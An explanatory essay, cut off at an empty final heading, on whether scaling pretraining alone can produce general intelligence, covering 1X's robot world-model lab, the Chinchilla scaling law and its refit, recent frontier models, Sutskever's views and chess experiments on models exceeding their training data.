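# Can scaling pretraining alone reach general intelligence?

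## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the three claims in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly everything people can do, though definitions differ. Developers train today's AI models in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a broad body of recorded data such as text, images or video. Shorter stages then adapt the model to a use. Researchers and companies disagree about which stage general intelligence could come from. Some think the decisive data has to go into pretraining, because adapting a finished model comes too late. Others think no amount of recorded data is enough and a system also has to learn from the results of its own actions. Much of the argument now concerns robots, because the web has plenty of text and video but almost no record of what a robot's joints and fingertips sense while it works.

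### 1X's slogan and the reasons for it

On 4 June 2026, 1X, which makes a humanoid robot for the home, announced a research group devoted to pretraining, the 1X World Model Lab (1X, 2026). A world model predicts how a scene will change, often by generating video. The lab is led by Sam Sinha, a founding research scientist at the video-generation company Luma AI before he moved to 1X. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, gave the launch a slogan: "You can't fine-tune your way to AGI." Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a small, specific set of examples.

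The journalist John Koetsier summarises the two men's case in *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*. Børnich argues that AI's big advances came from feeding models the right data in the right order: text, then images, then video. He thinks the common mistake is to add a small amount of robot data only after a model's general training, which contained none. Sinha calls that practice "fundamentally broken" and says, "You need to see your most important tokens from step zero." Tokens are the small pieces of data, such as fragments of words or patches of an image, that a model learns from.

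These two statements conflict slightly, because a sequence that runs from text to video would introduce movement late, and Sinha wants it there from the first step. Børnich is probably describing the history of the field rather than a timetable for one model. In 1X's announcement, Sinha also says that embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) is too important to be a fine-tuning problem. That is a statement of priorities and gives no reason to expect one order of training to work better than another.

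1X (2026) makes a better argument in *From Video to Action*, a January post introducing an earlier robot model. Many robot companies start from a model pretrained on images and text and add an output for motor commands. 1X argues that this pretraining rewards recognising what is in a picture more than predicting how things move, so companies then need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot recordings to teach tasks that people find simple. On this account, pretraining determines what a model is good at detecting, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can only build on that.

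### From web video to a folded shirt

Suppose a company wants a robot to fold shirts. 1X's January model gives realistic amounts of data for the first three stages, although 1X tried it on steaming and ironing shirts, not folding them.

In pretraining, the model is trained on video from across the web, along with text captions. It predicts what the video shows, and the training software compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the model's weights (the 14 billion numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. 1X describes the data as web-scale but doesn't give the number of hours. For a sense of the quantities used in text training, Meta reported training its Llama 3 language models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model. Given a picture of a crumpled shirt and the words "fold the shirt", it can generate a plausible clip of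 hands folding the shirt, with the cloth draping about right, but the clip doesn't specify how far a motor should turn.

Mid-training follows, on a smaller body of data closer to the intended use. 1X used 900 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. The model can now generate video of the fold as the person folding sees it, with two human hands reaching in from the edge of the frame. However, 1X found that at this point the model still struggled to generate video of NEO at work.

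1X fine-tuned the model on 70 hours of recordings from NEO, which taught it what the robot looks like and how it moves. By 1X's count, 98.5 per cent of this material showed the robot picking things up and putting them down, so knowledge of folding would have to come almost entirely from the earlier stages. A separate model, trained on 400 hours of robot recordings, infers which motor commands lead from one generated frame to the next. Other companies use a more direct method called behaviour cloning, in which a person steers the robot remotely through repeated folds (teleoperation) and the model learns to copy the recorded commands. Both methods produce a controller that can attempt a fold.

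In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from its own attempts. It folds a shirt, a person or another model scores the result, and training makes the movements behind high-scoring folds more likely. The robot therefore gets practice in situations that no demonstrator recorded, such as a half-fold it has just gotten wrong. This practice is slow. In an early press trial of NEO, one garment took two minutes with a person steering, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. At that pace, a robot working nonstop could make 720 attempts a day.

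Simulation removes that limit for some skills, though cloth is harder to simulate than a ball. Skild AI, which makes robot-control software, says its S1 model learned soccer from more than 140 years of simulated play against itself, after drills based on human movement (Humanoids Daily, *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer*, 2026).

Post-training consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are very different kinds of learning. Fine-tuning by demonstration, like pretraining, trains the model to match recorded examples. The two differ in which examples the model sees, how many, and when. Reinforcement learning trains the model to achieve a result, without a recorded example to match.

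### Three claims

Børnich's slogan tangles together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Fine-tuning a model pretrained on other data cannot yield general ability.
2. Pretraining on broad enough data can.
3. Pretraining alone cannot, however broad the data.

If claim 2 means that pretraining is enough by itself, then exactly one of claims 2 and 3 is true. Claim 1 doesn't settle which, because it concerns a different training recipe. Suppose a model pretrained on text and pictures never learns to fold properly, whatever demonstrations a company adds at the end. This would show that adding robot data late didn't work. It would not show that mixing in the same demonstrations from the first step produces a robot that can fold, let alone one that can also cook and change a tyre. Both recipes might fail for the same reason, for instance that recordings of competent folding contain few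 botched folds and so teach little about recovering from one.

Claim 2 follows from claim 1 only with the added premise that recordings are sufficient if they are supplied at the right time. Claim 3 contradicts that premise. A person can therefore hold both claims 1 and 3, believing that physical data belongs in pretraining and that the robot must still practise.

1X's own position is close to this. The plan it published in June starts with web media, egocentric video, simulation, teleoperated robot data and "on-policy" data, meaning recordings of NEO acting under the control of its own model. 1X then plans to deploy NEO in the real world to collect more data and do reinforcement learning. In January 1X had already written that NEO could start improving from its own experience once it had some success across many tasks, even if that success was far from perfect. Børnich told NVIDIA's AI Podcast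 that for robots to be truly intelligent "they have to live and learn among us", which is nearly claim 3. So 1X does not claim that pretraining alone suffices, and showing that it falls short would not weaken the company's argument.

One can also reject claim 1 and accept claim 3. On this view, developers can pretrain on whatever data is plentiful, then rely on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the rest. Developers build chat assistants in roughly this way.

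The June plan makes claim 3 harder to test. If 1X feeds recordings of NEO's attempts into its next pretraining run, the new model will pretrain on experience that an older model gained by acting. A defender of claim 2 can count those recordings as data like any other, while a defender of claim 3 will answer that they exist only because a robot tried things. Unless the two sides first agree whether recorded practice counts as pretraining, both could claim the same experimental result as support.

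### How much "fine-tuning" covers

Claim 1 is hard to dispute and not very interesting if fine-tuning means only training on a small set of examples at the end. A few hundred demonstrations with shirts teach a model to handle only shirts. If fine-tuning includes everything after pretraining, claim 1 becomes the bold claim that no later training of any kind or amount, including reinforcement learning, can make up for data missing from pretraining.

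The wide reading also rules out most of robotics. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines the two main kinds of robot controller in current use. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a pretrained image-and-text model, and a world-action model (WAM) starts from a pretrained video or world model. In both cases, the developer adapts the pretrained model to output actions. The amount of data also complicates the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning. A company that adds tens of thousands of hours of robot recordings to a pretrained model is fine-tuning it if the order of the stages defines the term, but it is using hundreds of times as much robot data as 1X did at that stage.

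1X's January model is an awkward case for the slogan. Its robot data came last and was the smallest portion, and in a press release that month 1X itself spoke of internet-scale video data "fine-tuned on robot data". Yet the June announcement credits this line of work, with which 1X says NEO carried out tasks it had never seen, with convincing the company that it had found the right recipe. The success that 1X cites in favour of putting robot data first thus came from a model that received robot data last. (1X ran those trials itself and cites no outside repetition.)

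1X could reasonably reply that web video is already a kind of physical data, much closer to folding than text is, and that a model that also had robot data from the beginning might do even better. Testing this would require training two models on the same data in different orders. 1X published no such comparison with either announcement.

### Whether AGI includes physical work

Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be able to do physical work. OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, so dexterity would seem to matter, but the charter does not specify whether it is required. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), measures a system against skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and sets the threshold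 for "competent" AGI at the median skilled adult. Physical ability makes a system more general in this scheme but is not required. An informal test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak does require physical ability, because the machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

A system could meet the Google DeepMind definition without handling physical objects. There would then be no particular reason to call robot recordings the "most important tokens", and claim 1 would become a question about fine-tuning language models, for which experience with robots is only indirect evidence. Under Wozniak's test, the robotics evidence is central. Martial Hebert, a roboticist for more than four decades, told Fortune (2026) that handling a cup involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physics of contact, and is much more complex than predicting the next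 word of a sentence.

Børnich's own usage suggests the physical reading. In a podcast interview recounted in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, he gives his aim as "physical AGI", meaning the creation of an abundance of labour throughout society. This describes a hoped-for effect but sets no threshold that a tester could check. Koetsier paraphrases the slogan as a statement about AGI "for robots". 1X did not use the term AGI in its June announcement, which stated the thesis that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem". Sinha's and Børnich's reasons apply to this much narrower thesis rather than to the slogan.

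### Who gains from which answer

The companies that argue about training stages also sell products that depend on the answer. 1X offers NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, as Sifted reported at the robot's launch. When NEO cannot do a job, its owner can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely, and each session helps train the company's underlying model, according to SMARTmania. Owners may decline to share data, but Børnich speaks of a kind of social contract under which the first buyers provide it. If general robots need physical data from the first step of pretraining, then a company with a fleet of robots in people's homes has data its competitors cannot easily buy. 1X itself describes data as the only lasting competitive advantage in embodied AI.

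Pretraining is also expensive, so arguing for it means arguing for raising money. *Humanoid Robot Developer 1X Targets $1 Billion in New Funding* (Ma, Mascarenhas and Pau, September 2025) reported that 1X wanted as much as $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion, more than twelve times its valuation that January. Skild AI raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation above $14 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026).

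The German manufacturer NEURA Robotics (2026) has a stake in the opposite answer. It also trains its Neuron AI model on robot data, but its customers fine-tune that model for their own tasks and share the resulting skills across their robots, so its business depends on fine-tuning being able to teach a model a lot. Nvidia, which invested in Skild's round, sells chips for training models at every stage, so it does well whichever side is right.

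## The case that scaling pretraining is enough

The idea that pretraining could produce general intelligence by itself comes from language models, which learn by predicting the next token of a text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The error that training reduces is called the loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given the text so far)

Here p is the probability the model gave the correct token, ln is the natural logarithm, and the loss is measured in units called nats. Suppose a text reads "She put the ice cream mix in the freezer, and by morning it had frozen." If the model gave "frozen" a probability of 90 per cent, its loss on that token is 0.11. At 50 per cent the loss is 0.69, and at 1 per cent it is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole body of text.

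Next-token prediction leaves little room for shortcuts, because a model can nearly always do slightly better by learning one more regularity. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, by contrast, can get a perfect score from a few features of ears and snouts, and then it has nothing left to learn. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience training next-token predictors, treats this lack of shortcuts as one of several conditions that must hold for more data and computing power to help at all.

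### From prediction to ability

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, set out the argument at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. He describes how a model's loss, measured in bits per character, falls during training. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 to 4. The loss falls below 3 as the model learns which words tend to appear together. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and from then on most of its mistakes concern meaning.

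Those mistakes barely affect the loss. A model that picks pronouns at random will write that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Eliminating this error would save less than 0.02 bits per character, because it affects only one letter in a long sentence. Having a character die and then speak ten sentences later adds even less to the loss. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that the remaining gap between models and people consists of errors like these, about causes, intentions and what happens to ice cream in a freezer. Once a model has learned the easy patterns in text, it can improve further only by learning the harder ones that would prevent these errors.

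A network could also predict the answers to sums by memorising them. Gwern argues that a network does start this way, because a table of memorised sums is easier to learn than addition. But the web contains far too many sums for any table, so past a certain point the most efficient way to predict the answers is to add.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same argument. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well, a model must "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and circumstances, so a good enough predictor has to infer these. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive that month, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described next-word prediction as learning a "world model", meaning an internal account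 of people and their situations, not a video predictor like 1X's.

Some evidence supports this. In *Will scaling work?*, an essay written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, Patel (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal activations. The believer also points out that training on code makes language models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that the models learn some structure that the two share.

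His sceptic replies that a compressed product of learning is different from the ability to learn. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and someone who has been taught relativity isn't cleverer than Plato for knowing it. If the compression happens during training, the finished model may hold the results without being able to produce new ones. The Othello experiment doesn't settle this, since it shows only that the model learned to represent the board during training.

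Gwern himself called the thesis logically impeccable but said it felt like a magic trick, because many algorithms are universal in theory and useless in practice. He worried that training might require more text than exists, or that the model might go on learning surface detail forever. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles weren't limiting progress yet. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay in reply to enthusiasts like him, accepts that a perfect predictor would be intelligent but asks why the next affordable increase in size should bring a model close to one. Its author thinks the enthusiasts are relying on a single precedent, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. That seems to me the right objection to press, because the argument from prediction to ability describes a perfect predictor without showing how much scaling it would take to get near one.

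The best-known advocates of scaling defend a large role for pretraining, but none of the following statements commits them to pretraining alone. Asked whether the GPT approach is part of AGI, Gwern answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." He wondered whether laboratories would soon be discussing a model a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robot data, as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks. A note added to the essay in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes" in reply. In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he also judged that the hypothesis was holding up. Sutskever told Patel in the same 2023 interview that the current paradigm would go very far but was quite likely not the form AGI would take. Patel thought in 2023 that a model with the lowest achievable loss could automate most cognitive labour. He gave a 70 per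 cent chance of AGI by 2040, but from scaling together with better algorithms and hardware.

### The Chinchilla law

How much does scale lower the loss? In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law, and this one takes its name from Chinchilla, the model the team went on to train:

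L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, which is another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A and α determine how much loss a model adds by being finite, and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows.
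- B and β do the same for a finite amount of text.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text (D), so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing power. The predicted loss is then 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

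The hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss that a bigger model could remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. The rest is the floor E, which no model can get below. Because the floor makes up most of the loss, the total falls only from 1.94 to 1.81. The smaller model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and the larger model's to choosing among six. Believers and sceptics can both cite this calculation, depending on whether they measure the loss from zero or from the floor.

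The original coefficients were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, leaving out five outliers. They found that the DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added further error. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The revised values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

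| | Loss with published coefficients | Loss with revised coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The published formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, slightly below the revised floor, so under the revised fit no amount of computing would reach it. The difference is well within the uncertainty about E, so I take it only as a warning about forecasts that depend on knowing how much further the loss can fall. The revision doesn't change the team's practical advice to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

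*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the same data and got almost the same coefficients as Besiroglu and colleagues, but found that the formula fits less well than more flexible statistical methods. The DeepMind runs stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so both rows of the worked example are extrapolations, and the second goes very far beyond the data.

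### Why a lower loss doesn't tell you what a model can do

Even if a company pays for the hundredfold increase and gets exactly the loss that the formula predicts, it still won't know what the new model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, while an ability such as algebra may depend on very few. Two models could reach the same loss, one by learning more celebrity names and the other by learning more algebra.

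Gwern said he did not know what abilities a further 30 per cent reduction in loss would bring. He also estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats, the usual unit of the formula he took it from. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter, and the leap in ability that had impressed him came with a smaller change in loss than he thought. That would make scaling look more powerful, and the link between loss and ability even harder to extrapolate.

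Chinchilla poses a more awkward problem for the original argument, because it seems to predict text about as well as people do, yet it is not a general intelligence. English text averages very roughly four characters per token, so its loss of 1.94 nats per token comes to about 0.7 bits per character, the level Gwern gave for people. The texts differ and the conversion is crude, but Patel's sceptic also says that models already beat humans at next-token prediction. Gwern's argument could still hold, because he imagined a model that matches a person on every string of text, and an average can't show that. A model can predict names, dates and stock phrases better than any human reader, and this can offset much worse predictions where the text calls for reasoning.

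*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* explains how a model's loss can improve without a matching improvement in its abilities. A model trained on a broad scrape of the web learns common patterns first and rare ones later. Early on, getting better at predicting web text also means getting better at arithmetic and code, because the scrape contains some of each. Later, the model is learning forum slang and gossip, and advanced mathematics is so rare that learning it takes an enormous model and enormous amounts of data. More scale should still help with hard problems, but very slowly.

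Developers can fix this by changing the training text. If they fill it with the kind of work they want from the model, a much smaller model can learn to do that work. The essay credits this approach for much recent progress, including small models that outperform much larger ones from a few years ago, and says that nobody does Chinchilla-style pretraining on web text any more. Models also don't need to train on easy material before difficult material. Good models can often predict mathematics better than a stranger's blog, because the mathematics follows from what came before.

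The essay is relevant to 1X's demand that a model see its most important tokens "from step zero". It argues that training on easy data first and hard data later generally hurts, because the model forgets, and that a developer with a massive dataset of exactly the right kind should train on it throughout. Developers save their best data for the end because they have little of it, and at the end it makes up a larger share of what the model sees. On this view, Sinha would be right only if 1X had enough robot data. The essay is about language models and presents its claims as practitioners' experience, without experiments, but it does explain when each order of training should work better.

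### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3

OpenAI's model Orion, as it was known during development, was the closest thing to a public test of more pretraining. In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the last flagship. According to the Obsolete Newsletter's summary of a November 2024 report in The Information, Orion beat its predecessors, but employees who had used it found the improvement far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was reportedly better at language tasks and perhaps no better at coding.

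OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and presented it as a step in scaling up pretraining, which it called unsupervised learning. By OpenAI's own measurements, the model answered more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model, and made up fewer answers. On competition mathematics, it beat GPT-4o but scored far below o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

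That pattern fits the account in which models learn common patterns first and rare ones later. More pretraining added knowledge, while a different kind of training improved mathematical ability more, and for less money. GPT-4.5 was a messy test, though, because OpenAI also changed the post-training and published no parameter count, token count or computing figure. The modest gain is consistent with the scaling law, which predicts that a tenfold increase in computing, starting from Chinchilla, lowers the loss by only about 0.07. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4.5's loss matched the company's prediction.

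GPT-5 followed in August 2025, apparently with less training computation than GPT-4.5. In September, the research group Epoch AI explained that extra spending on post-training then improved a model more than the same spending on pretraining. Fully applying the new post-training methods to a base model as large as GPT-4.5's would have taken time and chips that OpenAI couldn't spare, so it built on a smaller one. Epoch expected total training computation to rise again in later models. Its comparison of the two models is an estimate, since OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-5 either. If Epoch is right, post-training was the better use of extra money in 2025, but pretraining could still bring large gains at a higher price.

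Google reported better results with Gemini 3, released in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited the improvement to both pretraining and post-training and wrote on X that he saw no walls ahead. Google didn't disclose how much computing power it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the pretraining gain came from a larger run, better text or a better model design. Only a gain from a larger run would support the claim that scale is enough. Models have kept improving since, but developers now change the data, the design and the reinforcement learning all at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from pretraining.

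### The supply of text

Scaling a model in Chinchilla's proportions takes ten times as much training text for every hundredfold increase in compute. The first hundredfold increase over Chinchilla would require 14 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 was trained on, and the second would require 140 trillion.

The formula also implies a limit on how far the loss can fall if the text stops growing. If D stays at 15 trillion tokens while the model grows without bound, the term for model size approaches zero but the term for text stays the same, so the loss approaches about 1.77 with the published coefficients or 1.85 with the revised ones. More computing power alone can't lower the loss below that limit. Developers would have to find more text or get more out of the text they have.

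Extrapolating loosely from scaling curves, Patel's sceptic supposes that a model would need 10^35 arithmetic operations of training to write a scientific paper reliably, and concludes that this would take about 100,000 times more data than exists. That shortfall is roughly the right size for a run that large. At 20 tokens per parameter, and with the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the run would need nearly 40,000 times as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. The 10^35 figure is the weak part, because it depends on the assumptions that a model must learn to write papers by predicting ordinary text and that nobody finds a more efficient method.

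Finding more ordinary text won't close a gap that size. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but so much of it is music, game footage or silence that transcribing all of it would probably give less text than Llama 3 was trained on. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, but they do so sparingly. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* puts current practice at fewer than four passes, and only over selected high-quality portions.

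The remaining option is text written by models, which gave discouraging results in 2024. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, researchers told The Information that adding synthetic text to Orion's training had made it resemble older models in unwelcome ways. By August 2026 synthetic data was a normal part of training, according to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*. Laboratories use it, along with solutions and written-out reasoning from paid experts, to provide examples of skills that rarely appear in natural text, such as proving new theorems or building whole codebases. The essay warns that carelessly made synthetic data is very repetitive and that models overfit to it.

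Critics of scaling predicted some of this in 2024. They argued that synthetic data would fill particular gaps in a model's training but would not replace human text in bulk. That is close to what has happened, although the gaps turned out to include mathematics and programming, which are a large part of what people want from the models. The critics also said that commercial pressure would push developers towards smaller models, and GPT-5 fits that prediction if Epoch's account is correct. Their point that scaling laws describe prediction error and do not guarantee new abilities remains true.

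The critics' suggestion that progress might already be close to a plateau now looks wrong. When Patel wrote in late 2023, GPT-4 could resolve 1.7 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults. By February 2026 models had done so well on a cleaned-up version that OpenAI said the test no longer measured coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Reinforcement learning contributed to that progress, so the progress doesn't show that pretraining is enough. The critics put the chance of reaching AGI by scaling alone at practically nil. They could be right either because progress stalls or because developers stop relying on scaling alone, and so far the second has happened.

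### Sutskever's second thoughts

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). That November he told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had plateaued. The Obsolete Newsletter, which relays the interview, points out that SSI had much less money than its competitors, so it suited him to say that scale mattered less. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 13 December, he said, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). His reason was the limited supply of data. The Decoder reports that he compared training data to fossil fuel and said there is "but one internet".

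This was less of a reversal than it sounded. He had told Patel in 2023 that the data would run out one day and that developers would then need other ways to improve their models. He had since changed his estimate of when that would happen.

In his second interview, published by Patel on 25 November 2025 as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever now dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He granted that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but didn't believe it would transform everything. His deeper objection was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but doesn't make the mistakes that models make. If he is right, more text would not fix the problem, even if more were available.

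Patel's believer in scaling argued in 2023 that comparing a model with a child is unfair, because the child's genome carries the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed. He thinks it fails for mathematics and programming, which people learn from relatively few examples even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, though he allows that human neurons may simply do more computing than we think.

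Patel offered a different defence, suggesting that the data may already give a model the equivalent of thousands of hours of practice, and that a model doesn't need to generalise well if the data covers practically everything. Sutskever agreed that pretraining's main strengths were the amount of data and not having to choose it. But he thinks its success gave people the wrong idea of the goal. Because more pretraining made models better at almost everything at once, people came to picture AGI as a finished mind that can already do every job. By that standard, he said, a human being isn't an AGI, since people know little at first and learn on the job. He would rather build something like a very gifted student and let it learn after release.

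Many took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. Three days later Sutskever corrected this on X, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He had told Patel that he had ideas about a better learning method but could not discuss them freely, so nobody outside SSI can yet test whether they work.

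## Whether a model of recorded data can exceed its data

Sutskever hasn't said publicly what is missing, but critics of pretraining had already proposed two answers. One is that a model trained to predict what people write can't become much better than those people. The other is that copied skills break down over long tasks, because each mistake can take the model further from the situations in its data. Both arguments have a mathematical form with explicit assumptions, and researchers have since worked out when those assumptions hold.

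### The ceiling argument

Pretraining makes a model approximate the distribution of its corpus, meaning how often each continuation follows a given passage. Scaling improves the approximation. People wrote most of the web, and very little of it shows thinking beyond what people can do, so even a perfect approximation would rarely produce such thinking.

Suppose a base model is given the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". Even if the model had worked out a cure from the medical literature, writing it down would be a bad prediction, because web pages that begin this way go on to say that no cure exists or to advertise a supplement. Adding the date 2050 to the prompt doesn't help, because text with that date on today's web is mostly fiction. Fine-tuning the model on questions and answers makes it imitate the people who wrote the answers, who didn't know the cure either.

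This argument is compatible with Gwern's. He may be right that good prediction requires much understanding, but the model may still not use that understanding to say anything new. Late in training, it may even improve its predictions by reproducing people's errors more exactly. Text also leaves many questions open, because several explanations can fit the same observations and a model in pretraining can't run an experiment to choose between them, as a scientist would.

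The argument weakens the case for superhuman AI more than the case for AGI. A system that matched a good chemist at chemistry and a good lawyer at law would be more general than any living person, even if it were no better than those experts in their own fields. The training data contains examples of both kinds of work, though mostly the finished product and not the thinking behind it.

### Averaging out mistakes

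Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a simple version of the ceiling. Suppose k experts answer the same questions, and a model learns from an unlimited supply of their answers without knowing who gave which. A perfect learner then reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its expected score is the average of theirs:

score(model) = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the model can't beat the best expert.

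The proof applies to a model that gives each answer with exactly the probability it learned. Users can change those probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers, and near zero the model nearly always gives the most likely one.

In a hypothetical chess position, players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and choose each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and near temperature zero almost always. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because the players' mistakes are split among six different moves. If half the players chose the same bad move, however, the model would choose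 it almost every time at temperatures near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real chess games. They took about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site, and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the game records. They trained each model only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

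At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 (the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first). They were therefore rated higher than every player whose games they had learned from, by up to 500 points. At temperature 1 the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts. In Stockfish's evaluations, the advantage was concentrated in a few positions, probably those where a weak player might blunder. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by more than five percentage points in those positions, but by only about two on average.

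The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was too uniform, because the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions and left fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since they tested only three rating limits and could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames.

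Ratings of 1000 and 1300 led to about the same playing strength, which suggests that the gain from averaging is limited. Averaging removes only the mistakes that players don't share. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning from games against itself, played far better than the best programs of its time.

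### Combining what different people know

The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. On the web, though, lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model that reproduces the average answer on each topic gives more weight to people who know that topic. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same authors, tested this effect and two other ways for a model to outperform its sources.

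One study built a network of facts about invented people and places, then simulated experts who each knew part of it. It trained small language models on the experts' writing. Strictly speaking, this was fine-tuning, because the models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, but the invented facts could not have come from that text.

With averaging, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent correctly, although each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and wrong in random ways about the rest. Choosing the right expert worked even better. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, even if each knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts.

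Abreu and colleagues then asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, the model had to say where the writer of a song was born when one expert knew who wrote the song and another knew where that songwriter was born. It answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing from which words often appear together. Rewording the individual facts in the training data raised the score to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step (the songwriter's name) raised it to over 60 per cent, because each step was then a fact that some expert knew.

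This last test comes closest to showing whether a model could discover things by combining what different people know, and its result was by far the weakest. In the team's preliminary trials, a larger model didn't help much, but more worked examples of combining facts did. For questions like these, the contents of the data seem to matter more than scale. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't cover the discovery of new skills.

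### Asking for the best work

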